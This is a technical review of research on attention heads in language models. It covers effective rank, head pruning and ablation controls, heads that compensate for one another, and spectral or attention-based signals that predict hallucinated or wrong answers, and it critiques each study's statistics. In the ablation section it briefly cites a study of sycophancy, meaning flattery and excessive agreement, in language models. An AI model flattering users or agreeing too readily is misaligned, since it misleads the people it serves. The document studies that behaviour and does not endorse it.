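| Measure | Before the loop | After 400 looping steps |
|---|---|---|
| Algebraic rank, all rows | 100 | 100 |
| Effective rank, all rows | 100 | 69 |
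| Stable rank, all rows | 100 | 6.2 |
| Effective rank, last 100 rows | 100 | 5 |

Effective rank computed over a sliding window shows the loop clearly, while the effective rank of the cumulative matrix still mostly reflects the text before the loop. Searching the text for repeated phrases would be simpler, so rank is useful here only if it changes before the repetition appears in the text.

### Pruning high-rank and low-rank heads

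Sun and colleagues removed each group of heads from the Instruct and Thinking variants of Qwen3-Next. The Thinking variant reasons at length before it answers. They tested the models on MATH-500 (competition mathematics), GSM8K (school mathematics) and a needle-in-a-haystack test, in which the model must find a fact hidden in a long text.

The paper gives no sample sizes, but all 18 accuracies it reports are multiples of 1/32 after rounding. Each test therefore almost certainly used 32 questions, even though MATH-500 contains 500. The table converts the percentages into correct answers out of 32:

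| Model | Heads removed | MATH-500 | GSM8K | Needle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | None | 24 | 32 | 30 |
| Instruct | High-rank | 22 | 31 | 29 |
| Instruct | Low-rank | 8 | 24 | 15 |
| Thinking | None | 25 | 31 | 29 |
| Thinking | High-rank | 21 | 29 | 20 |
| Thinking | Low-rank | 8 | 24 | 14 |

Removing low-rank heads did far more damage than removing high-rank heads in most of the tests. The 32 questions are enough to show differences as large as 22 against 8, but too few to show that removing high-rank heads is harmless. The Instruct model lost one needle question without those heads, but if the two runs were independent samples, the true loss could be as high as about 16 percentage points.

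The Thinking model's results contradict the claim that high-rank heads are largely redundant. Removing them lowered its needle score from 90.6% to 62.5%, or nine fewer correct answers. Removing low-rank heads led to 15 fewer correct answers, but the difference of six could be due to chance.

Sun and colleagues suggest that high-rank heads store every token, while low-rank heads select the important ones. Another possible explanation is that the heads differ in memory span. If low-rank heads forget quickly, they may handle recent context, which every task requires. High-rank heads would hold older content, which could matter more for a model that writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Neither explanation has direct support yet.

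The experiment also lacks a control on the full tests, because it removed random heads in only one worked example, a problem about rotating a complex number. The model solved the problem without the random heads and without the high-rank heads, but its output fell into a loop of second-guessing when the low-rank heads were removed.

The paper's method, Joint Rank-Norm Pruning, removes the heads with the highest weighted sum of rank and nuclear norm. The reported results do not separate the effects of norm and rank. The method reduces state memory by 38.9%, but these states have a fixed size. If the model also has softmax layers, their cache grows with the text, so the saving becomes a smaller share of total memory as the text gets longer.

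### Shrinking every state instead of removing heads

Nazari and Rusch kept all the heads but shrank their states by removing some of the key dimensions from each, then briefly fine-tuned the models. At half the state size, a Gated DeltaNet model with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 58.0% to 58.3% on standard benchmarks with the two best selection methods, compared with 59.4% for the original. Choosing the dimensions at random gave 57.8%, so the state has a lot of spare capacity and the choice of dimensions matters little at that size.

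Retrieval declined more, with the halved model's needle score falling from 81.3% to 61.9% on texts of 4,000 tokens. Qwen3.5 9B still scored 100% after its linear-attention states were halved, possibly because its softmax layers do most of the retrieval. If the same is true of Qwen3-Next, removing low-rank heads may have lowered the needle score by damaging the model generally rather than by removing its retrieval mechanism.

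Nazari and Rusch also give a reason to prefer a high rank. A state with uneven singular values responds more strongly to some queries than to others, so an error along a strong direction can outweigh a query along a weak one. They prove that the worst-case amplification of relative error is at least 1/√u, where u is the rank utilisation. At a utilisation of 1%, it is at least tenfold. In a DeltaNet model with three quarters of its state removed, the two selection methods that performed best also left the highest utilisation. These findings are compatible with the pruning results in Qwen3-Next, because the studies use different measures and remove different parts.

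### Retrieval heads that change from token to token

A head can have a stable rank profile and still do different things at different steps. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) study softmax heads that copy information from the context. They count a head as active at a step if the token it attends to most is part of the fact hidden in the context and is also the token the model produces next.

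In Llama 3.1 8B, about 13 heads were active at an average step, but 238 of the 1,024 heads were active at least once. The overlap between successive steps (heads active in both divided by heads active in either) averaged 0.28, which for two sets of 13 heads means five or six in common. Across the five models tested, the overlap ranged from 0.28 to 0.51.

Lin and colleagues conclude that a fixed list of heads misses most of this activity. They found that the overlap between the active heads and a fixed list of the strongest retrieval heads falls from 0.35 to 0.124 when the list grows from 20 heads to 100. But a longer list lowers this measure automatically. An average of 13 heads are active, so even if all of them were among the 100, the average overlap would be only 0.13. The reported overlap is about 95% of that maximum, so nearly all the active heads came from a fixed pool of 100.

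The changes within that pool still matter. Lin and colleagues ran each step once to find the active heads, then disabled them and ran the step again. Accuracy fell much further than when they disabled a similar number of heads from the fixed list or at random. Part of the difference is due to selection, since they chose heads already attending to the right answer.

These results are compatible with the stable groups in Qwen3-Next. A state matrix accumulates over many tokens, so it usually changes little between steps. A softmax head computes a new row of attention weights at every step and can shift to a different token immediately. A stable rank therefore does not show that a head has the same function at every step.

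### Rank in diffusion decoding

Diffusion language models generate all positions together and refine them over successive denoising steps. The matrix has the same number of rows at every step, so a change in rank cannot come from the text getting longer.

*On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) measured how similar each token's vector was to the same token's vector in the next layer, at every decoding step. The similarity stayed high through most of decoding, especially in the middle layers, which shows that each layer changes the vectors only slightly. These measurements give no information about rank, because different tokens' vectors could be alike or different in both layers.

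In *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion*, Du and Ma (2026) tracked effective rank over the decoding steps of ELF, a model that starts from random noise and predicts a clean vector of 512 numbers for every token. The effective rank of the predicted vectors rose from about 15–18 at the first step to 152–160 at step 10, while the rank of the noisy vectors stayed near 474. The first predictions are probably alike because the model has only noise to work from, so its best guess is close to an average over many texts.

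The rank rose well before the decoded tokens stabilized. In a 32-step run, only 1.0% of the tokens decoded at the first step matched the final text. This share was 76.2% at step 20 and 89.5% at step 24. Du and Ma say that their experiments do not prove that the rise in rank causes the tokens to stabilize.

They also lowered the rank deliberately, by restricting the vectors to 32 directions at every step. The model then produced highly repetitive text, in which 92.6% of adjacent token pairs repeated an earlier pair. Because repetition is easy to predict, the text's perplexity under GPT-2 Large was only 7.53, which would normally suggest good text. The forced restriction removes information that the trained decoder expects, so a model that reaches a low rank through its own training might behave differently. The curve and the test both concern whole token vectors, not individual attention heads.

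## Finding specialised heads by rank and testing them by ablation

Rank measures how varied a head's output is, but not what the head does or whether the model depends on it. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu uses rank to find candidate heads, checks which tokens they attend to, and then removes them to see what the model can no longer do. The study covers seven model configurations. The smallest has 51 million parameters, and Xu trained it six times with different random seeds. The largest, OLMoE, has 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion for each token.

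### Induction heads and previous-token heads

An induction head continues a sequence that appeared earlier. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and the current token is "Ada", the head attends to the earlier "Lovelace" and raises the probability that "Lovelace" comes next. The induction head usually relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which attends from each token to the one before it. That head adds information about "Ada" to the vector for "Lovelace", so the induction head can find a token that follows "Ada".

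*Spectral Probe-Circuits* tests this ability with 2,000 synthetic sequences. Each contains a random pair of tokens, A and B, and ends with a second A, so the correct next token is B.

### The three steps

**Rank.** Xu records each head's output at the final A in every sequence and computes the energy effective rank of the resulting matrix. Repeating this at many checkpoints gives a curve over training, which one score summarises:

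```
score = sum over checkpoints of
        max(rank - 1, 0) * increase in log(training tokens)
```

A head that writes the same vector for every text has rank 1 and scores zero. A head that stays at rank 21 while the number of training tokens grows tenfold adds 20 × 2.3 = 46 to its score.

A high score doesn't identify the head's task, so the second step measures how much the final A attends to particular positions. For induction, the target is the token after the earlier A. Selectivity is the attention on the target divided by the average attention per other token, and a head is placed in the induction group if its selectivity is at least 50. If the rest of the attention is spread evenly over 256 tokens, a selectivity of 50 puts only about 16% of the attention on the target.

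The third step, ablation, sets the outputs of the whole group to zero and measures accuracy. Xu compares the result with two controls. One removes the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers, to test whether removing any heads there would do as much damage. The other removes every head in those layers. If this lowers accuracy only a little further, the group accounts for most of what those layers contribute to the task.

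### Four heads in a small model

The 51-million-parameter model had to recall a codeword from earlier in a text. For one seed, Xu looked for the heads whose rank changed most while the model was learning the task, and found four in the first layer. Their ranks rose from about 2 to between 22 and 25, out of a possible 32. Early in training, these heads probably read from the same default position in every text. Later they attended to the codeword, so their outputs varied with it.

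The table shows the effect of removing heads at training step 4,000:

| Heads removed | Codeword accuracy | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 1.71 |
| The four candidates | 0.15 | 1.82 |
| Four other heads in the same layer | 0.85 | 1.80 |
| All 16 heads in the layer | 0.13 | 3.96 |

A figure caption in the paper gives a fall from about 0.96 to 0.20 at this step, while the tables give 0.84 to 0.15, but the effect is large in both cases. Ablating the other four heads raised the loss on ordinary text by almost as much as ablating the candidates did but left codeword accuracy unchanged, so the candidates matter specifically for this task.

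Finding the specialised heads required some knowledge of the task, although Xu describes the signal as label-free. Xu took the measurement at the position where the model had to answer and over the period when accuracy rose.

The evidence from a second seed is less clear. Rank identified four heads in that seed's last two layers, and removing them lowered accuracy from 0.53 to 0.27. Removing heads 3, 6, 14 and 15 of the first layer, the candidates from the first seed, lowered it slightly further, to 0.25. Xu concludes that both seeds use these first-layer heads. If so, rank missed half of the second seed's circuit. But the random control for this seed covered only the last two layers, so removing any four first-layer heads might have lowered accuracy by a similar amount.

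### Where the rank score stops helping

In a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, removing the six heads with the highest rank scores cut induction accuracy from 16.1% to 0.85%, compared with 10.6% for the random control. Only three of the six were induction heads, and removing any one of these alone lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. The other three were previous-token heads, each of which lowered accuracy by at most 1 point when removed.

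The score found less of the circuit in Pythia 410M. Removing the six heads with the highest scores lowered accuracy from 3.7% to 2.1%. Removing all 11 heads that passed the attention test lowered accuracy to zero, but only three of those 11 were among the 30 highest-ranked heads.

In the three models with about a billion active parameters, the rank score alone mostly selects general-purpose heads in the first two layers. Xu therefore applies the attention test to every head in these models and does not use rank to choose the induction groups.

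This may be partly because the score weights training by the logarithm of the token count. The first 64 of Pythia 1B's 143,000 steps therefore carry about 35% of the total weight, so a head that starts with a high rank can get a large score before it has learned much.

Xu also claims that 17% to 19% of heads are identifiably specialised, regardless of model size. The count covers only the top 21% of heads by rank score, and most of those fit one of the six attention patterns Xu tests for, so the cutoff largely determines the result. The models compared have 124 to 410 million parameters, a 3.3-fold range, not eightfold as the paper states. A second method, which compares each head's induction selectivity with selectivity for random positions, gives about 18% for Pythia 160M and 410M. But Xu acknowledges that it gives 26% for Pythia 1B, 5% for OLMo 1B and 27% for OLMoE.

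### Causal claims from a 1% baseline

The larger models are rarely right on the synthetic test, even with all their heads. The table converts the percentages into correct answers out of 2,000:

| Model | Heads in the group | All heads present | Group removed | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 3 | 81 | 5 | 88 |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 20 | 1 | 44 |
| OLMoE | 4 | 96 | 0 | 26 |

Random guessing would almost never be right, so even 20 correct answers show some induction. The falls are also too large to be sampling error. But a low baseline leaves little room to distinguish a specific effect from general damage. In OLMoE, for example, ablating four random heads produced 73% of the fall that ablating the chosen heads did.

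Results from random controls can also vary widely. Xu repeated the control for a broader group of 11 heads in Pythia 1B, and accuracy across nine random draws ranged from 0.65% to 36%, compared with 4% for the intact model. Some heads must normally suppress the right answer, but Xu could not identify them. Removing the 11 chosen heads reduced accuracy to zero, which no random draw did, though one came close. The evidence is stronger for OLMo 1B, where accuracy under the same kind of control stayed between 0.75% and 1.95%.

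For OLMoE, ordinary text provides better evidence. At positions where the next token had already appeared in the text, removing the model's four induction heads reduced accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random heads from the same layers. The experiments support the claim that these small groups contribute to induction, but the synthetic accuracies are a poor guide to how much they contribute.

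Controls from the same layers can also be noisy. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, drew ten random controls for each test and found that their effects varied widely in early layers. On a task of continuing sequences such as days of the week, removing five chosen heads from Pythia 1B lowered the score by 38 points, while removing random heads lowered it by 21 on average, with a standard deviation of 29.5.

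A group can also be too large to have a separate control. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), one group contained 443 of Pythia 2.8B's 1,024 heads, including more than half the heads in each of 17 layers, so any layer-matched control had to share heads with it.

### Rank rises before the attention pattern appears

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed heads through training. The table shows the strongest induction head in Pythia 1B:

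| Training tokens | Energy effective rank | Induction selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.54 billion | 27.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.07 billion | 13.2 | 3.9 |
| 6.3 billion | 48.1 | 172 |
| 80 billion | 26.4 | 148 |
| 300 billion | 28.3 | 182 |

The rank rose tenfold well before the head became an induction head. All ten induction heads sampled from three models showed an early rise, but the sample included only induction heads, so it can't show how often a head with rising rank becomes one. Sink heads also had high scores, often higher than induction heads.

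A falling rank does not necessarily mean that a head is damaged. This head's rank fell from 48 to 28 while its selectivity stayed high. A fall in rank need not indicate damage in Pythia's first-layer heads either, because their starting rank of about 60 only reflects random, untrained attention.

Attention patterns are also an imperfect guide. Three early induction heads in Pythia 1B later became sinks, and removing them at the end of training made no difference to induction. In OLMoE, another head lost its induction pattern and began attending to earlier copies of the current token. A test based only on the final attention pattern would miss this head, but removing it still reduced induction by 3.1 points, probably because finding the earlier copy is one step of induction.

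### Rank is not importance

Suppose a model must answer yes or no, and one head supplies all the evidence. The head writes 10 along a single direction for yes and −10 for no, which makes the right answer's logit 10 higher than the wrong one's. Its output has rank 1, so its score from *Spectral Probe-Circuits* is zero, even though ablating the head would reduce the model's accuracy to chance.

The table compares this head with two others whose outputs have the same norm. One writes random noise in 64 directions that no later layer reads, and the other writes the same vector for every text. The table reports increases in loss, in nats.

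| Head | Energy effective rank | Squared output length | Cost of replacing with zero | Cost of replacing with the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no signal | 1 | 100 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Unread noise | 64 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant vector | 1 | 100 | Depends on later layers | 0 |

Rank gives the highest value to the only head that is certainly useless. Output length can't separate the three at all.

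The pruning tests on Qwen3-Next suggested that real models can also depend on low-rank heads. The layer-transplant experiments do not contradict this, because they tested low-rank layers outside their original network.

### Importance from output size

Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, derives a link between output size and the cost of removal. Let z be the list of all entries in a head's output for one text. A second-order approximation to the rise in loss when z becomes zero is

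```
cost  ≈  -g·z  +  0.5 * sum of (h_i * z_i^2)
```

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to z, and h_i is the curvature for entry i, which measures how quickly the gradient changes. If the gradient is zero for every text and every curvature equals α, the increase in loss from ablation is α/2 times the squared length of the output, averaged over texts.

The squared length equals the sum of the squared singular values, so the formula does not depend on rank. Outputs with singular values 2, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 1, 1 have the same predicted drop in performance from ablation, although their effective ranks are 1 and 4.

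The conditions are hard to meet because gradients are rarely zero for every text, and comparing heads requires the same curvature in all of them. The approximation also holds only for small changes. For the yes-or-no head, the full second-order formula predicts an increase in loss of about 0.003 nats, while the true increase is 0.69. Asiaee presents the result for heads as an optional extension, and the main experiments do not use it.

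As with rank, the projected head output is the safer choice for comparing heads by size.

Output size works well for finding near-inactive sink heads but is less reliable for choosing among active ones. *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) removed six heads at a time from a classifier. The F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) fell by 0.007 when the heads were chosen by the size of their contribution, by 0.009 when they were chosen by how far they pushed the model towards the answer, and by 0.014 when the two criteria were combined. These differences are small, but they fit the idea that direction matters as well as size.

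*Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of flattery and excessive agreement in language models, identified one influential head only through ablation. The head's output size and five measures of its attention were unremarkable.

### Importance from gradients

The other common score uses the first term of the same approximation. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, multiply a head's output by the gradient, take the absolute value for each text and average over texts:

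```
importance = average over texts of |g·z|
```

Scoring all the heads takes one forward and one backward pass per text, whereas ablation needs a separate run for each head. *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data* (2026) still uses a version of this score and recomputes it at every training epoch.

The gradient score correctly gives zero to noise that no later layer uses. But it underrates the yes-or-no head, which scores only 0.0005. The model's predictions are so confident that a small change to the head's output would barely affect the loss, even though removing the head would severely damage performance.

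The absolute value prevents helpful and harmful effects on different texts from cancelling out, but it also hides whether a head helps. *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025) keeps the sign to separate supportive heads from harmful ones.

On a task where Pythia 1B had to remember which person lived in which city, Xu raised accuracy from 49% to 86% by removing five harmful heads, all of which attended to the right city. Four of the five were mainly sink heads, and removing any one of the five improved the result.

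### Replacing a head with zero or with its mean

Setting a head's output to zero also removes any constant part that later layers rely on, so those layers receive inputs unlike the ones they were trained on. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) notes this limitation of its own ablations and suggests replacing the output with its mean instead.

Under the idealised conditions above, Asiaee's formula shows that the damage from replacing an output with zero depends on the output's average squared length, while the damage from replacing it with its mean depends only on its variance. If an output is 10 for half the texts and 12 for the other half, its average square is 122 and its variance is 1. Replacing it with zero would therefore do 122 times as much damage as replacing it with its mean of 11.

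Mean replacement is usually the better test of whether a head carries information about the text. It can understate a head's role when all the test prompts share a template, because the mean may still contain what the template requires, such as a signal that the next word should be a name. Zero replacement better shows what happens if an engineer deletes the head. Reporting both shows how much of the damage from deletion comes from losing the head's constant average output.

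*Spectral Probe-Circuits* uses zeros, while Xu's study of more complex tasks uses means, so their effect sizes are not directly comparable.

### Heads that compensate for one another

A head can be important even if removing it alone does nothing, because other heads may supply the same information. In the 51-million-parameter model, removing each of the four candidate heads alone lowered accuracy by 0.01, 0.04, 0.07 and 0.25, a total of 0.37, while removing all four together lowered it by 0.69.

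Larger models behave similarly. For a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the park, John gave a book to", the model should answer "Mary". Xu found that removing the heads that attend to "Mary" in Pythia 1B raised accuracy by 7 points, while removing those that attend to "John" lowered it by 33. Removing both groups lowered it by 53, and on average the model then preferred "John".

Michel and colleagues separately removed each of the 96 encoder heads in a translation model. Only eight removals changed translation quality significantly, and half of those improved it. But performance fell sharply when they removed more than about 20% of the model's heads together.

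One way to detect compensation is to divide the damage from removing two heads together by the sum of the damage from removing each alone. A ratio above 1 suggests that each head partly compensates for the loss of the other, while a ratio below 1 suggests that their effects overlap, for example because one head depends on the other's output. *Gotta Catch them all* calls pairs with a ratio below 1 redundant, but Xu uses "redundancy" for the four heads above, whose ratio is about 1.9.

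Compensation also makes importance scores go out of date, because removing one head can make its substitute essential. *Greedy-Gnorm* (Guo and Sheridan, 2026) therefore recomputes its scores after every removal. It multiplies the sizes of the gradients for each head's query, key and value weights, then removes the head with the lowest product. A BERT model with about 20% of its heads left had 90.1% accuracy, compared with 96.8% for the full model. The method did better than ranking heads by attention entropy, but the two methods differ in both the score and how it is updated, so the comparison does not show how much recomputing helped.

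## Predicting wrong answers from rank and other spectral measures

Ablation shows what a head contributes across many texts, but users usually want to know whether a particular answer is wrong. Several studies test whether singular values can predict this. Most measure token vectors or attention weights, so they do not test whether the rank of a head's output Z predicts errors.

The usual measure is AUC, also written AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. An AUC of 0.36 is as informative as one of 0.64, because reversing the score turns one into the other.

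### The effective rank of ten sampled answers

In *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) ask a model the same question several times and take the residual stream vector of each answer's last token at one or more layers. These vectors form the columns of a matrix, and its effective rank is the uncertainty score. The main experiments use ten answers and only the middle layer, so the matrix has ten columns and the score lies between 1 and 10.

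This matrix compares whole answers with one another. It contains no head outputs, and its rank could be high even if every head's output in each run had low rank.

The method treats a high rank as disagreement. Suppose answers with the same meaning have identical vectors, answers with different meanings have perpendicular ones, and all the vectors have the same length:

| Ten sampled answers | Effective rank |
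|---|---|
| All the same | 1 |
| Nine the same, one different | 1.75 |
| Five of one, five of another | 2 |
| All different | 10 |

In this idealised case, the squared singular values are proportional to the number of answers with each meaning. The energy effective rank would then equal the exponential of discrete semantic entropy, an older score that uses a second model to group answers by meaning and takes the entropy of the group sizes. As expected, the two approaches perform similarly.

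The table gives the average AUC over four question-answering datasets (TriviaQA, SQuAD, BioASQ and Natural Questions). EigenScore, the best baseline for two of the models, also measures the spread of the sampled answers' hidden vectors, using the determinant of their covariance matrix.

| Model | Effective rank | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.764 | 0.762 (EigenScore) |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 0.755 | 0.752 (EigenScore) |
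| Mistral-7B | 0.777 | 0.775 (discrete semantic entropy) |

Effective rank came first in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, but its average lead in AUC was only 0.002 to 0.003. With 1,000 questions, half answered wrongly, the standard error of an AUC of 0.77 is about 0.015. Errors partly cancel when two methods score the same answers, but confidence intervals are still needed to judge leads this small, and the main table has none. Effective rank has a clearer advantage in speed, taking 9.5 seconds per question compared with 11.7 for semantic entropy, because it needs no second model.

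The researchers followed earlier work in using the middle layer instead of choosing a layer on the test data. Their comparison of sampling temperatures is less strict because it reports the best of four layer choices for effective rank. Even so, on Mistral-7B, asking the model to judge its own answer did better on average than effective rank at the lowest and highest temperatures tested. Using five layers instead of one did not improve the average AUC for Llama-2-7B with ten answers.

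Wang, Wei and colleagues also tried to detect errors from a single answer by computing the effective rank across every three consecutive layers and averaging the results. This average was about 1.9 for most answers and predicted errors with an AUC of about 0.57. Nearly all of the signal therefore came from comparing several answers. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the rank across those answers will be close to 1 and the comparison will miss the error.

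### Following the spectrum during generation

A detector that works on a single answer would take less compute, and it could stop a bad answer early. *EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) joins the hidden vectors from several layers at each token and computes singular values over a sliding window of recent tokens. It turns each spectrum into 22 features, including its entropy, the gaps between its largest values and its distance from the spectrum of pure noise. A small recurrent network, trained on labelled answers, processes these features step by step.

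Across seven models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, the best version reached AUCs of 0.82 to 0.94. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, it scored 0.894, compared with 0.871 for a detector based on attention spectra. The researchers fixed the window length and other settings on validation data before testing.

The labels are a bigger problem. For each passage in the HaluEval dataset, the model answered either the real question or an unrelated one written by another model. Answers to the unrelated questions were labelled as hallucinations. A detector could do well by recognising that a question does not fit its passage, without learning anything about wrong answers to sensible questions. The paper gives no sample sizes and tests hallucination on only this dataset.

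In a second test, the detector had to separate general questions from legal ones. It scored 0.924 on the same Llama model, but a plain cosine distance scored 0.920 without training on the legal questions, so the recurrent network and the spectra added almost nothing on this test.

The proposed mechanism is also unclear. Hallucinated sequences had larger leading eigenvalues, which Ettori and colleagues interpret as concentration in few directions, but these sequences also had higher entropy, which indicates spread across more directions. Both can be true if the hidden vectors had larger norms, since eigenvalues grow with the norm and entropy does not.

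### Perfect prediction on 200 problems

In *The Spectral Geometry of Thought*, Liu (2026) measures how steeply the singular values of the matrix of a text's token vectors decline by fitting σ_k ∝ k^(−α), where σ_k is the k-th largest singular value. For a matrix of a given size, a larger α means that the spectrum is more concentrated in the largest singular values, so the effective rank is lower.

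Six models each attempted 200 reasoning problems. Liu then trained a logistic regression to predict from the slope which answers were correct, using five-fold cross-validation, and reported the best of four groups of layers for each model:

| Model | Problems solved | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65% | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 56% | 0.995 |
| Phi-2 | 27% | 0.974 |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29% | 0.947 |
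| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 36% | 0.945 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0% | 0.500 |

The mean AUC of 0.893 includes a placeholder of 0.5 for Pythia, whose AUC is undefined because it got no answers right. The mean over the other five models is 0.972, but that figure is too optimistic because Liu chose the best layer group for each model from the same results that the table reports.

Choosing among four groups cannot by itself produce an AUC of 1.000 from 130 right and 70 wrong answers, so a hidden cue is more likely. In Qwen2.5-7B the AUC is already 0.937 at layer 0, where the model has done little or no reasoning. The slope can depend on length, since a short text has only about as many singular values as tokens. If the model solved the short or simple types of problem and failed the others, the slope could separate right from wrong answers merely because it differs between types. Cross-validation would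 not reveal this, because it can put problems of the same type in both the training and test folds. Liu reports no baseline that uses length or problem type.

Results on new tasks fit this explanation. On 40 problems from four new categories, such as code tracing and logic puzzles, the AUC fell to 0.600 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.44 for Qwen2.5-3B. With 20 right and 20 wrong answers, 0.600 is about one standard error above chance.

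Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. The main text links correct reasoning to a lower slope, and the average slopes for Qwen2.5-7B fit this (0.942 for right answers, 1.014 for wrong ones). On the new tasks, right answers had the higher slope in the layer reported (0.728, against 0.684 for wrong ones), but Liu describes the direction as unchanged.

### Correcting attention spectra for sinks

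*Spectral Geometry of Attention* corrects the spectra of attention matrices for the influence of sinks by weighting each token by the average attention it receives. The largest eigenvalue of the reweighted matrix is always 1 and corresponds to the part that all tokens share. The other eigenvalues measure how well attention preserves differences between tokens.

In the earlier sink head, each of the 100 tokens gives 0.9 of its attention to the first token and 0.1 to itself. The ordinary participation ratio of A, divided by the number of tokens, is 0.01, the same as if the head read only from the sink. After reweighting, it is 0.59, which reflects the weak copy of each token that the head still passes on.

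The paper builds an uncertainty score, SAUQ, from this ratio. It picks one head in each of the middle layers and updates a confidence value at every generated token:

```
confidence = 0.2 · (token probability)
           + 0.8 · (participation ratio) · (previous confidence)
```

The score averages the negative logarithm of this confidence over the answer and takes the highest value among the layers. Here a low ratio suggests a wrong answer, whereas for sampled answers a high rank did. The two rules are compatible because the ratio comes from a matrix of how positions in a single text attend to one another, while the rank comes from a matrix of how much separate answers differ. When the ratio is close to zero, SAUQ reduces to the average log-probability of the tokens plus a constant, so token probability is a large part of the score.

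The evaluation uses the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much the quality of the remaining answers improves as the most uncertain ones are discarded. A perfect ordering scores 1 and a random one scores 0. The question-answering figures are averages over four datasets, and the summarisation figures are averages over two. RAUQ uses the same update rule with a simpler attention signal, the weight on the previous token.

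| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, questions | Llama-3.1-8B, summaries | Qwen2.5-7B, questions | Qwen2.5-7B, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAUQ | 0.383 | 0.507 | 0.372 | 0.358 |
| RAUQ | 0.368 | 0.414 | 0.394 | 0.332 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.372 | 0.446 | 0.342 | 0.381 |
| Best method using ten samples | 0.421 | 0.386 | 0.440 | 0.359 |

The gain on Llama's summaries is the best evidence that an attention spectrum can add information beyond token probability, because RAUQ includes token probability in the same way as SAUQ. The 0.2 weight and the choice of layers also come from RAUQ, so they were not tuned to favour SAUQ. But the gain does not fully carry over to Qwen, where plain token entropy did better on summaries.

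Answer length explains about half of SAUQ's lead over RAUQ. Comparing only summaries of similar length reduced the lead from 0.093 to 0.046. Most of the remaining lead came from XSum, a set of news articles, where it was 0.078 and grew with article length. On SAMSum, a set of chat dialogues, the lead shrank from 0.066 to 0.013. For all four question-answering datasets, the confidence interval for the lead before controlling for length includes zero.

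### Entropy, dispersion and divergence

Some simpler attention statistics can be computed without singular values. In *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026) compute one minus the sum of the squared attention weights in each row, then average over tokens and heads. The result is 0 when every token attends to only one token and rises as attention spreads. They reason that training has not yet settled the spread-out patterns, and so predict that these patterns accompany wrong answers.

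The tests covered five models and five datasets with 4,183 to 20,000 test questions each. Without any training, the signals had these average AUCs:

| Signal | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Attention entropy | 0.736 |
| LLM-Check attention score | 0.685 |
| The model's stated confidence | 0.655 |
| Token entropy | 0.646 |

The second row is close to a direct test of a spectral measure. The LLM-Check score uses the log-determinant of A, which is the sum of the logarithms of its singular values. Under a causal mask, this is also the sum of the logarithms of each token's attention weight on itself. The score matched attention entropy on mathematics but did worse on the other four datasets. However, it used only one layer, while the entropy score averaged all of them.

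Attention entropy in this form is partly a spectral measure, because its average over all n tokens equals 1 − (Σσ²)/n, where σ are the singular values of A. It depends on the sum of the squared singular values but not on their distribution, so a pure sink head and a purely diagonal head both score 0. Rank could add the missing information, but the study did not test whether this helps predict errors.

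The signal was the best untrained score on the three Qwen3 models, but token entropy did better on Llama-3.1-8B. Length may also matter, because harder questions can lead to longer reasoning, which gives each token more places to attend. The nine baselines did not include answer length.

van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, measures how far each head's attention is from uniform. For a token that can attend to T others, this divergence is log T minus the entropy, so it rises with context length. A head that reads equally from ten tokens scores 2.3 in a context of 100 tokens and 4.6 in a context of 1,000.

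A logistic regression on the averages for all heads reached AUCs of 0.77 to 0.95 for three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. The datasets contained 1,319 to 2,000 questions, except for TruthfulQA, which had 272 per random seed. As a check, van Dijk scored TriviaQA answers by length alone and got an AUC of 0.36, which van Dijk treats as a weak reverse correlation. Shorter answers were more often right, so reversing the score gives an AUC of 0.64, about the same as the average for token entropy in the study by Ostmeier and colleagues. The full detector scored about 0.84 on the same model and dataset, so length cannot explain all of its performance, but van Dijk does not measure how much remains after accounting for length.

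The two studies also disagree about how attention differs when answers are wrong. van Dijk found that attention was more extremely concentrated for wrong answers, especially at the highest values, whereas Ostmeier and colleagues associate errors with spread-out attention. Both findings could be true of different heads or tokens, but a single rule such as "collapsed attention means a wrong answer" has no clear support.

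More and Pawar (2026), in *Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, compute the average attention entropy of each layer and take the standard deviation across layers. They call this temporal dispersion, although at each step it measures variation between layers, not over time. Their classifier combines it with mean entropy, maximum entropy, and a measure of attention confidence.

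| Test | Output signals only | Attention signals only |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.690 | 0.699 |
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.626 | 0.675 |
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.582 | 0.658 |

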